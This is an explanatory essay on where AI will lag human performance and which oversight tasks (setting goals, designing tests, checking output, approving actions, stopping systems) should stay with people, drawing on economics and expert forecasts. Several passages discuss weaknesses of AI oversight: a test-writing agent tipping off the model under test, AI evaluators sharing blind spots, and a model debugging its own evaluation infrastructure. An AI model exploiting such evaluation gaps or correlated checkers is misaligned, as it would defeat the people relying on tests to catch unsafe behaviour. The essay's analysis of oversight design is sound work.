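# Where AI Will Lag Human Performance, and Which Oversight Tasks Should Stay with People

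## The question and the terms it needs

Oversight tasks are the jobs involved in supervising an AI system, such as deciding what it is for, testing it before release, checking what it produces and keeping the means to shut it down. AI systems now do some of these tasks, and companies, regulators and researchers disagree about which ones people should keep. Part of the disagreement is about ability, since forecasters differ over which tasks AI will do badly or master last. The rest is about cost, public acceptance and responsibility, and better models will not settle all of that.

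Suppose a company wants to release an agent, meaning an AI system that works through a task in many steps using tools such as email or a code editor. It needs to know whether the agent would give customer records to a persuasive outsider. A second agent writes a safety test with a simulated office, a fake database and a stranger who makes an urgent request. Another AI system reviews the test and finds it sound, and the company's agent passes. Someone must decide whether to rely on that result. Which of these jobs should a person have done, and why?

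Developers of safety tests already differ on which tasks they leave to people. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes a fully automated pipeline that generates scenarios, runs agents through them and uses GPT-5.4 as judge. Students with a background in AI labelled a sample by hand, but only to measure how often they agreed with the judge. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), an AI model also checked the generated scenarios, but at least two people then examined each one, and a scenario stayed in the benchmark only if both approved it.

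The choice matters because an AI author can make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so tips off the model being tested. An AI reviewer might catch that, or might share the author's blind spot. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a commentary on the safety document that Anthropic published with that model, raises the concern that agreement among the AI evaluators may reflect shared assumptions, because they came largely from one model family. The roles of evaluator and evaluated overlapped further with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* recounts that Anthropic, under time pressure, used it to debug the infrastructure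 for the model's own evaluation, and acknowledged the risk. Neither commentary shows that a test gave a wrong result, but both show why a second AI opinion is weaker evidence than it appears when it comes from a model closely related to the first.

### What AI can do in December 2026

Much of what a reader learned about AI's limits in 2024 is now out of date. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, though researchers may also have learned what to delegate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google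 that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises and approves. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time. In October it released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs.

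### Gaps, checks and trust

A capability gap is a task on which AI systems still perform worse than competent people. Housework is a large capability gap. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure in its review of where people keep an advantage.

The jagged frontier is the uneven pattern in which AI exceeds experts on some tasks and fails at others that seem easier to people. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The "frontier" comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster on work that suited the model, but their rate of correct answers fell by 19 percentage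 points on a task just outside its range. OpenAI's latest internal figures are similarly uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model.

This is hard to manage because the edges are invisible from outside. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that answers one prompt correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to one that looks much the same. The company in the opening case can therefore learn rather little from a good average score about the particular test in front of it.

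AI performance is uneven partly because programs can check some kinds of work more easily than others. A verifiable task is one whose success a person or program can check quickly and reliably, such as writing a function that must pass a set of software tests. Verifiable tasks suit reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that faster progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy, and cautions that progress in other work may not have sped up as much.

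A judgement task is one where success is slow or expensive to check, or where people dispute whether it was achieved. Choosing a research direction is the standard example, because years may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good, and experts may still disagree then. Bowkis and colleagues similarly distinguish "crisp" from "fuzzy" tasks, and they also separate fuzzy tasks by how easy they are to supervise. Recognising a bus in a photograph is easy to supervise, because anyone can see whether the answer is right, even though few people could write down the rule. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgement of the answer is systematically flawed, as it was when nineteenth-century physicists accepted a light-carrying aether on no good evidence. Having a person check the answers helps much less with these tasks. If developers train a model on that person's approval,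 the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones the person cannot see.

"Judgement" also has two senses that people often confuse. Margondai and colleagues separate knowing what to want from being able to tell whether a piece of work is good. Telling whether work is good is a skill that people can lose through disuse and in which AI can overtake them. It is much less clear what it would mean for AI to overtake people at knowing what they want.

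A trust-dependent task is one whose value depends partly on who does it, because others must rely on that party or hold it accountable. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic could redact confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose this and did so at the top of the report. If Anthropic's staff or Claude had written the same report word for word, outsiders would have had less reason to believe it.

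One job can fall under several of these headings. In the opening case, whether the safety test runs without crashing is verifiable. Deciding whether the test resembles the situations the agent will meet is a matter of judgement, and deciding whether to rely on it is a matter of both judgement and trust.

### Four reasons for keeping a task with a person

The simplest reason to keep a task with people is that AI does it worse. In *Automated Hardware Validation Test Plan Generation for Large Scale AI Datacenter Platforms* (2026), engineers reviewed AI-written test cases for two hardware platforms and accepted 18 of 23 on one and 13 of 19 on the other. Their review raised practical matters that the AI reviewers could not assess, including physical safety and whether a test was feasible. That justifies having an engineer read the list now, but the reason may no longer apply if AI improves. Newsroom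 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR recently asked models to design new evaluations, nearly the same job as the second agent's in the opening case, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. But it also reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

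AI may also cost more than a person for a task it does well. OpenAI valued its median agent use in October at $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices, so the cost of having agents check everything is not trivial. This reason for using a person disappears once the computing costs less than the person's time. But it can remain even after AI becomes better at the task, because a company may prefer to spend scarce computing on other work. Economists explain this by comparative advantage.

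Acceptance also matters, because people may not want AI to do a task even when it does it well and cheaply. In the Pew surveys that Margondai and colleagues cite, the share of US adults who are more concerned than excited about AI's spread into everyday life rose from 37% in 2021 to half, and only 10% are more excited than concerned. People who feel this general unease would not necessarily reject an AI safety reviewer. But opinion turned against AI while the models were improving, so we can't assume that people will become more accepting of AI as it becomes more capable.

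The remaining reason to keep a task with people is that a person ought to do it however good AI becomes. In 2024, scientists meeting at the International Dialogues on AI Safety stated that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin and colleagues argue that whoever directed the research and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, no matter how much of the work AI did. A person can lose a job or a licence over a bad decision, and it is hard to see an equivalent for a model.

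Arguments of this last sort often include a claim about ability. To find it, one can suppose that the AI never errs and ask whether a person should still do the job. The demand for human approval of self-improving AI rests partly on the fear that something will go wrong unnoticed, and that part would weaken if someone could show that it does not. But a public's claim to decide which risks it will run does not depend on anyone's error rate. A requirement based on present ability therefore needs a date for retesting, while a benchmark score is not a reason to drop one based on a right to decide.

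### The oversight tasks

The opening case contains only some of the work of supervising AI. In plain words, the main tasks are these:

- Deciding what is wanted: what the system is for, what counts as harm and how much risk is tolerable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities.
- Designing tests, which means turning those wishes into situations that would expose a failure.
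- Checking output. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), researchers set an AI agent from one model family to re-examine the work of agents from another. It agreed with 90% of their decisions on which papers to screen in or out. The researchers also checked small samples themselves, and describe this as a sanity check.
- Approving consequential actions. In one case that Anthropic reports, Claude found out why a pipeline had broken, mended it and tested the repair, but left the decision to put it into use to an engineer.
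- Inspecting physical sites, for instance to see whether the equipment in a data centre matches the records.
- Stopping a system, which takes both the authority and a working means of doing it.
- Answering for the result, to a customer, a regulator or a court.

Writers on oversight describe a person who intervenes directly in each decision as "in the loop" and one who monitors the system and steps in when needed as "on the loop". *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) adds "on the bridge" for an expert who sets up the evaluation, including its traps, before an automated run and does not review every response. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require versions of these roles.

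The tasks depend on one another. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless, and they point out that Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "leads" has a person approve the output but doesn't require that person to understand it. They propose an oral examination in which independent auditors pick a piece of research and the people responsible explain it without AI help. If those people cannot, work on it stops. For the company with the safety test, then, reserving the final decision for a person achieves little by itself. If AI systems wrote and reviewed the test and the person sees only the word "pass", that person has almost no basis for a decision.

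### What each kind of evidence can show

Benchmarks give every model the same tasks and marking, so they are good for comparing models and following trends, but they are worse at predicting performance on ordinary work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that many are outdated or narrow, or include questions that the models saw in training. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with companies' internal figures. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. At 80% success, the extrapolated estimate was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

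Internal figures of that kind describe real work, but staff choose which tasks to delegate and the company chooses what to publish. Outside assessors are more independent, though the company still controls what they can publish. Experiments on people working with AI isolate cause and effect better than benchmarks or company records can, but they age quickly. The largest synthesis that Margondai and colleagues discuss covers 106 experiments, most of them on systems older than today's leading models. Surveys record what people say they would accept, and forecasts record what experts expect. A law that requires a human overseer is good evidence of what legislators wanted, but only records from systems in use can show whether the overseer catches errors.

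## Arguments about which tasks AI will find hardest

Researchers have argued since at least the 1980s about which human tasks machines would take over last. Most of their arguments link how hard a task is for machines to some feature of the task, such as how old the human skill is or how easily a program can score the result. Economists also argue that people could keep some tasks even if machines did all of them better. The two kinds of argument lead to different conclusions about oversight, because better models can invalidate the arguments about ability but may not affect the economic ones.

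### Moravec's paradox: old skills and new ones

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests, but engineers could barely give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has refined the parts of the brain used for seeing and moving over an immense time, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Algebra feels harder to us than walking because we are bad at algebra, while our brains handle walking extremely well without our noticing. An engineer starting from nothing should therefore find algebra easier to build.

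A skill's age can't fully explain how hard it is for AI. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) points out that basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds a second condition, that doing the task better must have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Being good at communication gives an animal little advantage when others of its species are bad at it, so selection for that skill stayed weak until human culture began to develop rapidly.

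Erdil's version starts from the claim that genes hold too little information to specify a finished brain. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which would hold about 100 terabytes at one byte each. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes by Erdil's count. Genes can therefore specify only the brain's layout, some basic instincts and the way it learns, so evolution improved the learning method and left the content to be learned from experience. Erdil then finds that leading AI models already use at least as much computing as the brain and far more data. Where people still do better, their brains must be using a better method, and the best methods should belong to skills that were both old and valuable.

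This also explains why our sense of difficulty misleads us. People differ little in abilities that evolution has strongly selected for, and we tend to call a task easy when almost everyone does it about equally well. Research ability varies much more. Erdil therefore treats a wide gap between typical and outstanding performers with equal training as a sign that AI will take on a task early. On this basis, Erdil expected in December 2024 that AI would automate mathematics, scientific research and software engineering before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. By the same reasoning, teachers and pharmacists are less protected from automation, since they work in person but don't need unusual dexterity.

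The order has held up so far for mathematics and programming, and robots still fail at most household tasks. But Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, argues that nobody has tested the paradox properly. A fair test would sample tasks of every kind and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. AI researchers mostly think about tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as football, because they make good research problems, and tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web, because they make good products. Hardly anyone discusses tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Anyone who leaves those out will see a negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines, whether or not the paradox is true.

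Vision is an awkward case for Moravec's paradox. It is a valuable ability that evolved long ago, and people used to cite it as a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012, computers became much better at recognising objects when researchers began running neural networks on graphics processors. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. The paradox may therefore roughly predict the order in which AI will master tasks, but not when it will do so. A regulator who relies on it to keep site inspections in human hands could be surprised by a similar advance in robotics.

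### Polanyi's paradox: what people know but cannot state

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can recognise an adult's face in a baby photograph, but none of them could write down the rule they use. The labour economist David Autor applied this idea to automation. Someone has to specify every step of a conventional program, so computers could do only work whose steps people could state. Economists call this work routine and expected computers to take it over, leaving people the work that depends on tacit knowledge, which they cannot put into words.

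Moravec's and Polanyi's paradoxes both imply that riding a bicycle is hard to automate, but they have different implications for a lawyer's sense of which argument will persuade a judge. By Moravec's reasoning, that skill is an early candidate for automation because it is recent in evolutionary terms, while Polanyi's reasoning implies that it will be hard to automate because the lawyer can't fully explain it.

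For several decades Polanyi's paradox was a good guide to which tasks computers would find hard. *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor, 2024) describes how computers displaced clerks and production workers, who mostly followed procedures. Doctors, lawyers and managers gained, because cheap information made their judgement more valuable. Cleaners and restaurant staff kept their jobs, since these need eyesight and common sense, but their wages stayed low because most adults can do the work.

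Machine learning then made it possible to automate tasks that people could not reduce to explicit rules. In 2003 Autor and two colleagues had named driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque as examples of non-routine work, but Frey and Osborne (2013) reported in *The Future of Employment* that engineers could automate much of both. Economists had also thought medical diagnosis safe because doctors could not spell out their judgement, but developers trained systems to find the patterns themselves from many thousands of labelled images.

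Autor now describes AI as the reverse of earlier computing: good at picking up tacit knowledge from examples, and unreliable with facts, numbers and rules. The second part of that description has become less accurate, because OpenAI's internal model has since produced mathematical results with formal proofs, which depend almost entirely on following rules. The first part matters more for oversight. If an experienced reviewer feels that a safety test is wrong but can't say why, that isn't evidence that AI can't learn to notice the same problem. To train AI to do so, a developer would need many good and bad tests, and someone who could reliably tell which were which.

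### Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies technology and work, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, asked in 2013 what would stay hard once machines could learn from data. They thought engineers could already automate almost any task with enough data, apart from those behind a few engineering bottlenecks. They expressed the idea in an equation for economic output, Q:

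Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β

Here L_S is human labour on tasks that computers can also do, C is computer capital, and L_NS is labour on tasks that bottlenecks protect from computers. β, between 0 and 1, sets how much L_NS matters. Because L_S and C are added together, a firm can replace one with the other. L_NS multiplies the rest, so a firm with none of it produces nothing. As computing gets cheaper, workers move from tasks that computers can do to the protected tasks.

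Frey and Osborne divided the protected labour into three parts:

- Perception and manipulation. Homes are cluttered and objects irregular, and a robot that drops something has to notice and recover. They doubted that engineers would fully solve this within "the next decade or two".
- Creative intelligence. Programs could already generate novelty. The difficulty was stating what makes a new thing valuable, when people disagree about that and change their minds.
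- Social intelligence, which negotiation, persuasion and care require. Computers could not reliably read emotions in real time, and chatbots struggled even with plain text.

Learning from data has weakened the social bottleneck more than the others. In their 2023 reappraisal, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne concluded that AI could do many of the social tasks that people do remotely. Walmart was already using it to negotiate prices with some vendors. They expected long-standing relationships and face-to-face work to remain with people, and gave the example of Amazon, which kept human account managers for leading brands and used AI on smaller contracts.

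The creative bottleneck partly weakened. Models had become good at recombining existing styles, but Frey and Osborne doubted that they would produce breaks with the past, such as Marcel Duchamp exhibiting a urinal as art. A developer who wants something entirely new doesn't know what to optimise for. The physical bottleneck weakened least. Computer vision had improved, but Frey and Osborne expected self-driving vehicles to stay mostly in structured places such as mines and warehouses, because nobody can undo a fatal accident. This prediction was too cautious. Narayanan notes that self-driving cars are now on public roads and are much safer than human drivers.

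They also suggested in 2023 that language models might be near their upper limit because training data and money would run short. The later progress of OpenAI's research agents shows that this was badly wrong. The observation about not knowing what to optimise for has held up better because it doesn't depend on how large the models get.

Frey and Osborne also pointed out that engineers often automate a job by rearranging it, which people tend to overlook when they list hard tasks. Engineers automated street lighting by putting the lights on a circuit controlled from a substation, not by building a robot to climb lampposts with a torch. Amazon's warehouse robots navigated by bar-code stickers on the floor. Sealed sensors could similarly replace an inspector's visit to a data centre long before a robot can walk round the building and notice what a person would. AI's poor performance at a task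 as people now do it is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the task will resist automation.

### Feedback and simulation

*The Future of Employment* observed that computers do relatively well when people can readily measure and evaluate success. This idea underlies today's most common explanation of the jagged frontier. Reinforcement learning made it much more important, because a model can practise millions of times on whatever a program can score. Narayanan contrasts chess with law, where a model can't improve in the same way because it can't write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which were good. On this argument, judgement tasks will lag behind verifiable ones, and will lag most where results take longest to judge or are most disputed.

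The prediction that AI will lag on work that is hard to check has a good record. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any person at Go, chess and shogi by playing millions of games against itself. Progress in programming came later, and in mathematics later still, helped by Lean, a language in which a program can verify a proof. Epoch AI's finding that recent acceleration is concentrated in these fields also fits the prediction. It is harder to say how long the lag will last. In January 2026 Narayanan described reasoning good enough to replace experts in law or scientific research as very much unsolved. Anthropic estimates that Claude has since come to lead a substantial part of the company's own research under supervision. Some of that work is programming, but the gap between AI's performance on checkable and uncheckable work now looks smaller than it did.

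A score is also useless for training unless the AI has somewhere to practise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes this point in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026), using the robotics term "sim-to-real gap" for the difference between a simulation and the world. Lee reports that the company Figure used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated robot to walk, gathering years' worth of practice in a few hours. What it learned then worked on a real robot without adjustments. Hammering a nail is much harder to teach this way. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated hand that learned by trial and error alone gripped the hammer awkwardly. Unlike a floor, a hammer shifts in the hand, and a small mistake in simulating friction can teach the robot a technique that fails on a real nail. Ropes and half-full wine glasses are harder still. Developers must then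 pay people to demonstrate the task or let a clumsy robot learn on the job, and both are slow and expensive.

Lee argues that office work has the same problem, even though it happens on computers. Nearly every profession deals with other people and the outside world, which nobody knows how to simulate accurately. Despite what has happened to programming, Lee therefore doubts the common expectation that AI will massively disrupt most other professions in 2027 or 2028.

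This adds to the feedback argument, because a task can be easy to score and still hard to practise. It's clear whether a sale closed, but a model can't rehearse on a million realistic customers, and one that practises on simulated customers may learn tactics that work only in the simulation. Frey and Osborne had noted a similar problem with training self-driving cars on computer-generated scenes, since the data will lack any important feature of the road that the simulation leaves out.

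The gap affects testing as well as training. In the opening case, if the simulated stranger is less persuasive than a real one, the agent can pass the test and still hand over the records to a real stranger. To reduce that risk, somebody has to compare the simulated office with a real one, because the risk stays the same even if a second AI system runs the test ten thousand times.

### Whether skill carries over from verifiable tasks

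The feedback and simulation arguments both assume that training mainly improves a model at the kinds of task it practises. That may be wrong. A model that learns to write correct programs may also learn to break a problem into parts, notice contradictions and go back when an approach fails. These skills would also help it choose a research direction or judge a safety test. If they carry over well enough, models will improve at judgement tasks along with verifiable ones, and the lag will be short.

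History gives some reason to doubt that success at narrow tasks will carry over to open-ended work. AI researchers have repeatedly made that generalisation from chess, and Narayanan cites IBM's Watson as one of several systems that did well in narrow demonstrations and then disappointed elsewhere. Narayanan also suggests that there may be no single skill called reasoning for training to improve. But the old systems are a weak guide to the new ones. A chess program can't do legal work, whereas one language model writes code, discusses contracts and drafts experiments, so improvement at one of these tasks could carry over to the others.

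METR's staff saw models get better at designing evaluations, which also suggests that skill from coding may carry over to tasks that require judgement. But the improvement could also have come from training the models directly on examples that experts had graded. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to keep a judgement task out of training altogether and see whether performance on it rose as scores in code and mathematics did.

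Social skill is a better counterexample to Lee's argument. The social bottleneck weakened within ten years, even though nobody built an accurate simulator of human beings, because models learned conversation from an enormous written record of it. Simulation is therefore only one way around the problem. Another is to learn from email, contracts and meeting transcripts, though much of what happens in a negotiation or a site visit leaves no such record.

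Part of the feedback argument would hold even if carry-over were complete. The lack of a fast, reliable check slows a model's training and also makes it hard to know when to trust the result. Carry-over could solve the training problem without solving the trust problem. If a model became excellent at choosing research directions purely by training on mathematics, the company using it would still have no quick way to find out that it was excellent.

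### Comparative advantage

Economists have a reason to think that people would still have work even if AI did every task better than any person. The reason is comparative advantage, the principle that each task should go to the party that gives up the least other output by doing it.

Suppose an audit team checks code and interviews the engineers who wrote it. In an hour, an AI system can do 100 code checks or 10 interviews, and a person can do 5 checks or 2 interviews. The AI is twenty times as fast at checking and five times as fast at interviewing. But the AI gives up 10 checks for each interview it does, while the person gives up only 2.5, so the person should do the interviews.

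The gain is easy to see over a longer period, such as when the team needs 20 interviews and has ten hours each from the AI and the person.

| Who does the 20 interviews | Checks by the AI | Checks by the person | Total checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| The person | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The team completes 150 more checks if the person does the interviews, even though the AI interviews faster. Dividing the work this way still gets more done however fast the AI becomes, as long as the AI's hours are limited and its lead over the person is larger in checking than in interviewing.

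Comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. In an hour the person completes two interviews, which would take the AI twelve minutes, so no company would pay more for that hour than it pays for twelve minutes of AI. If AI time costs $200 an hour, the person can earn up to $40 an hour. If the company can run another copy of the AI for $10 an hour, the most it will pay the person is $2 an hour, which nobody can live on. The person still has a comparative advantage in interviewing, but the company buys the extra copy because it does the same interviews for less than the person's living costs.

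The dispute is therefore largely about whether AI time will stay expensive. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks it could. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he points out that AI needs computing power and people don't, so a shortage of computing limits only AI. In his example, a unit of computing used as a doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour's appointment, and a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient. Smith answers the objection that computing will become extremely cheap by arguing that abundant AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's most valuable uses and with it the cost of diverting AI to anything else.

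That answer holds only if new uses for computing appear as fast as new computing does. Otherwise, competition will push the price of AI time down towards the cost of running one more copy. Frey and Osborne's 2013 model assumes that firms can buy all the computing they want at a falling price, which is the opposite of Smith's condition.

Smith uses horses to show how his argument could fail. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but they needed urban land for stables and people to care for them, and there were better uses for both the land and the labour. People could lose out in the same way, because households and data centres both need energy. Smith expects governments to step in before AI's owners price everyone else out. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had said good jobs were possible, not guaranteed, and he argued for some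 limit on the land and energy that data centres may use.

In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman replies that the original post's argument depends on simplifications that no longer hold when AI is very capable. He objects that people may do worse work, not just slower work, and that few patients would choose a human surgeon over an AI with a better success rate. He also argues that explaining a job to a person may take longer than having the AI do it, and that the remaining jobs may change faster than people can retrain. Newman adds that Smith's appeal to government abandons the economic argument, since it relies on voters and politicians to protect people whom the market would not.

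The audit team example shows how much the first two objections can matter. The person's hour of interviewing saves twelve minutes of AI time, so the gain disappears if the AI spends twelve minutes briefing the person and reading the notes. Quality can matter even more, because an engineer with something to hide may give an honest answer only once, and a clumsy interviewer wastes that chance. Newman is more convincing about a world with plentiful AI. Smith's condition holds better today, while computing is scarce and companies have to choose where to use it, but that justifies keeping a task with people only until the price of computing falls.

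### Susskind's three limits on automation

The economist Daniel Susskind also starts from a world in which machines do every economically useful task more productively than people. He doesn't expect any firm technical boundary to last, because earlier ones, including the line between routine and non-routine work, have not. He describes three limits that could still leave people with work.

Susskind's general equilibrium limit is comparative advantage, applied to a whole economy in which prices and wages adjust. Cost already keeps some capable machines out of use. For example, a robot may fold laundry more productively than a cleaner and still be too expensive to buy. However, he has also built models in which people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks and their wages fall to zero. He considers the economic literature inconclusive on whether this would happen.

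Preference limits arise where people value the way someone does a task as well as the result. Susskind's best example is chess. After IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted games played by teams of one person and one machine. For a while these teams beat machines playing alone, an example of complementarity, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. But by 2017 machines had improved so much that it was no longer clear what the person contributed. Chess between people is still more popular now than it has been for decades, because spectators want to watch people play. Empathy can work in a similar way, since a dying patient may want somebody to feel their suffering rather than a system that correctly identifies it. These limits last only as long as the preferences behind them, and Susskind doubts that people would insist on a human doctor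 no matter how much better AI became.

The chess example should worry people who design oversight. Spectators still pay to watch humans play, but companies employ human checkers to catch errors. If a checker no longer catches anything the AI would miss, the company needs another reason to employ one.

Moral limits might reserve some tasks for people. They apply where people believe that a human being ought to do something, such as sentence a defendant or decide to fire a weapon. Some writers argue that only people are capable of moral judgement, others that only a person can be held responsible. Susskind includes aligning powerful AI with human values among these tasks, because most people working on alignment assume that people should do it. OpenAI was an exception as early as 2022, when it planned to train AI systems to do alignment research.

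Some moral limits on AI rest partly on results, such as wanting a human judge because human judges explain their decisions better. These limits weaken as AI improves. The belief that one person should answer to another for a punishment doesn't depend on results, but Susskind expects people to find it harder to keep as the results they are turning down get better.

The limits he describes match three of the four reasons for keeping a task with a person: cost, acceptance and obligation. At the start, he set aside the fourth reason, that AI does the task worse.

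### What the arithmetic leaves out of oversight

If the audit team follows the table and gives the person all the interviews and the AI all the checks, the two will produce the most output they can. But no person will check any of the code. The arithmetic shows no loss from this because it counts every check equally, whoever does it.

The value of an oversight check depends partly on whether the checker would make the same mistakes as the author. For example, an AI might write 1,000 pieces of code, ten of which contain a fault that both it and the AI checker overlook because they come from the same model family. The checker could review all 1,000 pieces in ten hours, and repeat the review all week, without finding any of the ten. A person might need forty hours to check 200 randomly chosen pieces, which the AI could check in two. But if the person notices such a fault half the time, the chance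 of finding at least one is about 65%, and the team can then search for others like it.

These arguments don't prove that the independent checker has to be human. An AI system from another developer may have different blind spots and could be much cheaper than a person, but models trained on similar data may still share faults.

The arithmetic also undervalues people who spend most of their time waiting, such as someone with the authority and the means to stop a system. That person produces nothing on an ordinary day, so a manager who maximises output will give them other work, and there may be nobody watching when an emergency happens.

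An economist could fairly reply that the team should count faults found instead of checks completed. By that measure, the person's week of checking might look worthwhile, and comparative advantage would then assign the work correctly. But the team would need to know how many faults its AI systems all miss, and it can't learn that from the systems themselves. It has to do some independent checking before it can estimate the value of independent checking.

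## Expert forecasts of what AI will do last, and how earlier forecasts fared

Theories about what is hard for machines suggest an order in which AI might take over tasks, but they give few dates. Someone writing a rule that depends on a capability gap needs to know roughly how long the gap will last, and the usual way to estimate that is to ask experts. Researchers have done this systematically since 2016, so some of the early forecasts can now be checked.

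### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) responded. In 2023 the project contacted about 20,000 authors from six venues, and 2,778 took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would not dominate the answers.

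For each milestone, half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI would reach it. The other half estimated the chance that AI would reach it within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

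*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examined the raw 2023 answers about when machines would do every task, and found that two ways of asking the question gave different results when they should have agreed. Among respondents who had to name a year, the median date for a 50% chance was 20 years away. Among those who had to give probabilities, the median answer reached 50% only at 40 years.

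The choice of milestone made an even bigger difference. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others forecast when engineers could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply. AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* show that the forecast dates for both milestones moved over the years but stayed far apart.

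| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 to 105 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so the respondents didn't necessarily contradict themselves.

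Perhaps "every task" brings to mind a list of technical problems, while "every occupation" brings to mind a nurse or a judge, with all the odd duties and relationships of the job. Some respondents may also have considered whether the public would accept a machine as a judge, although the question covered only whether engineers could build one. Adamczewski found that the occupation answers for 2100 formed one cluster near certainty and another near zero, while the task answers never split so sharply. Many researchers apparently think that some jobs will remain impossible to automate for the rest of this century.

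Adamczewski recommends combining the two questions and quoting a range. On that basis, the median expert in 2023 thought full automation 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. This range does not show how widely the experts disagreed. The middle half of their estimates for 2048 ran from 1% to 60%.

### Laundry and theorems

The 2016 respondents also estimated dates for 32 narrower milestones, each of which went to a random group of at least 24 people. One group estimated that it would take 5.6 years, until early 2022, for a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee. Another estimated that it would take 43.4 years, until late 2059, for AI to routinely prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, choosing what to prove and working without help.

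The laundry-folding milestone forecast in 2016 is now nearly five years overdue. Epoch AI finds that robots typically work three to ten times slower than people, and that developers rarely show them handling new objects or rooms without retraining. The milestone includes speed, so a robot that slow would miss it even if it folded perfectly.

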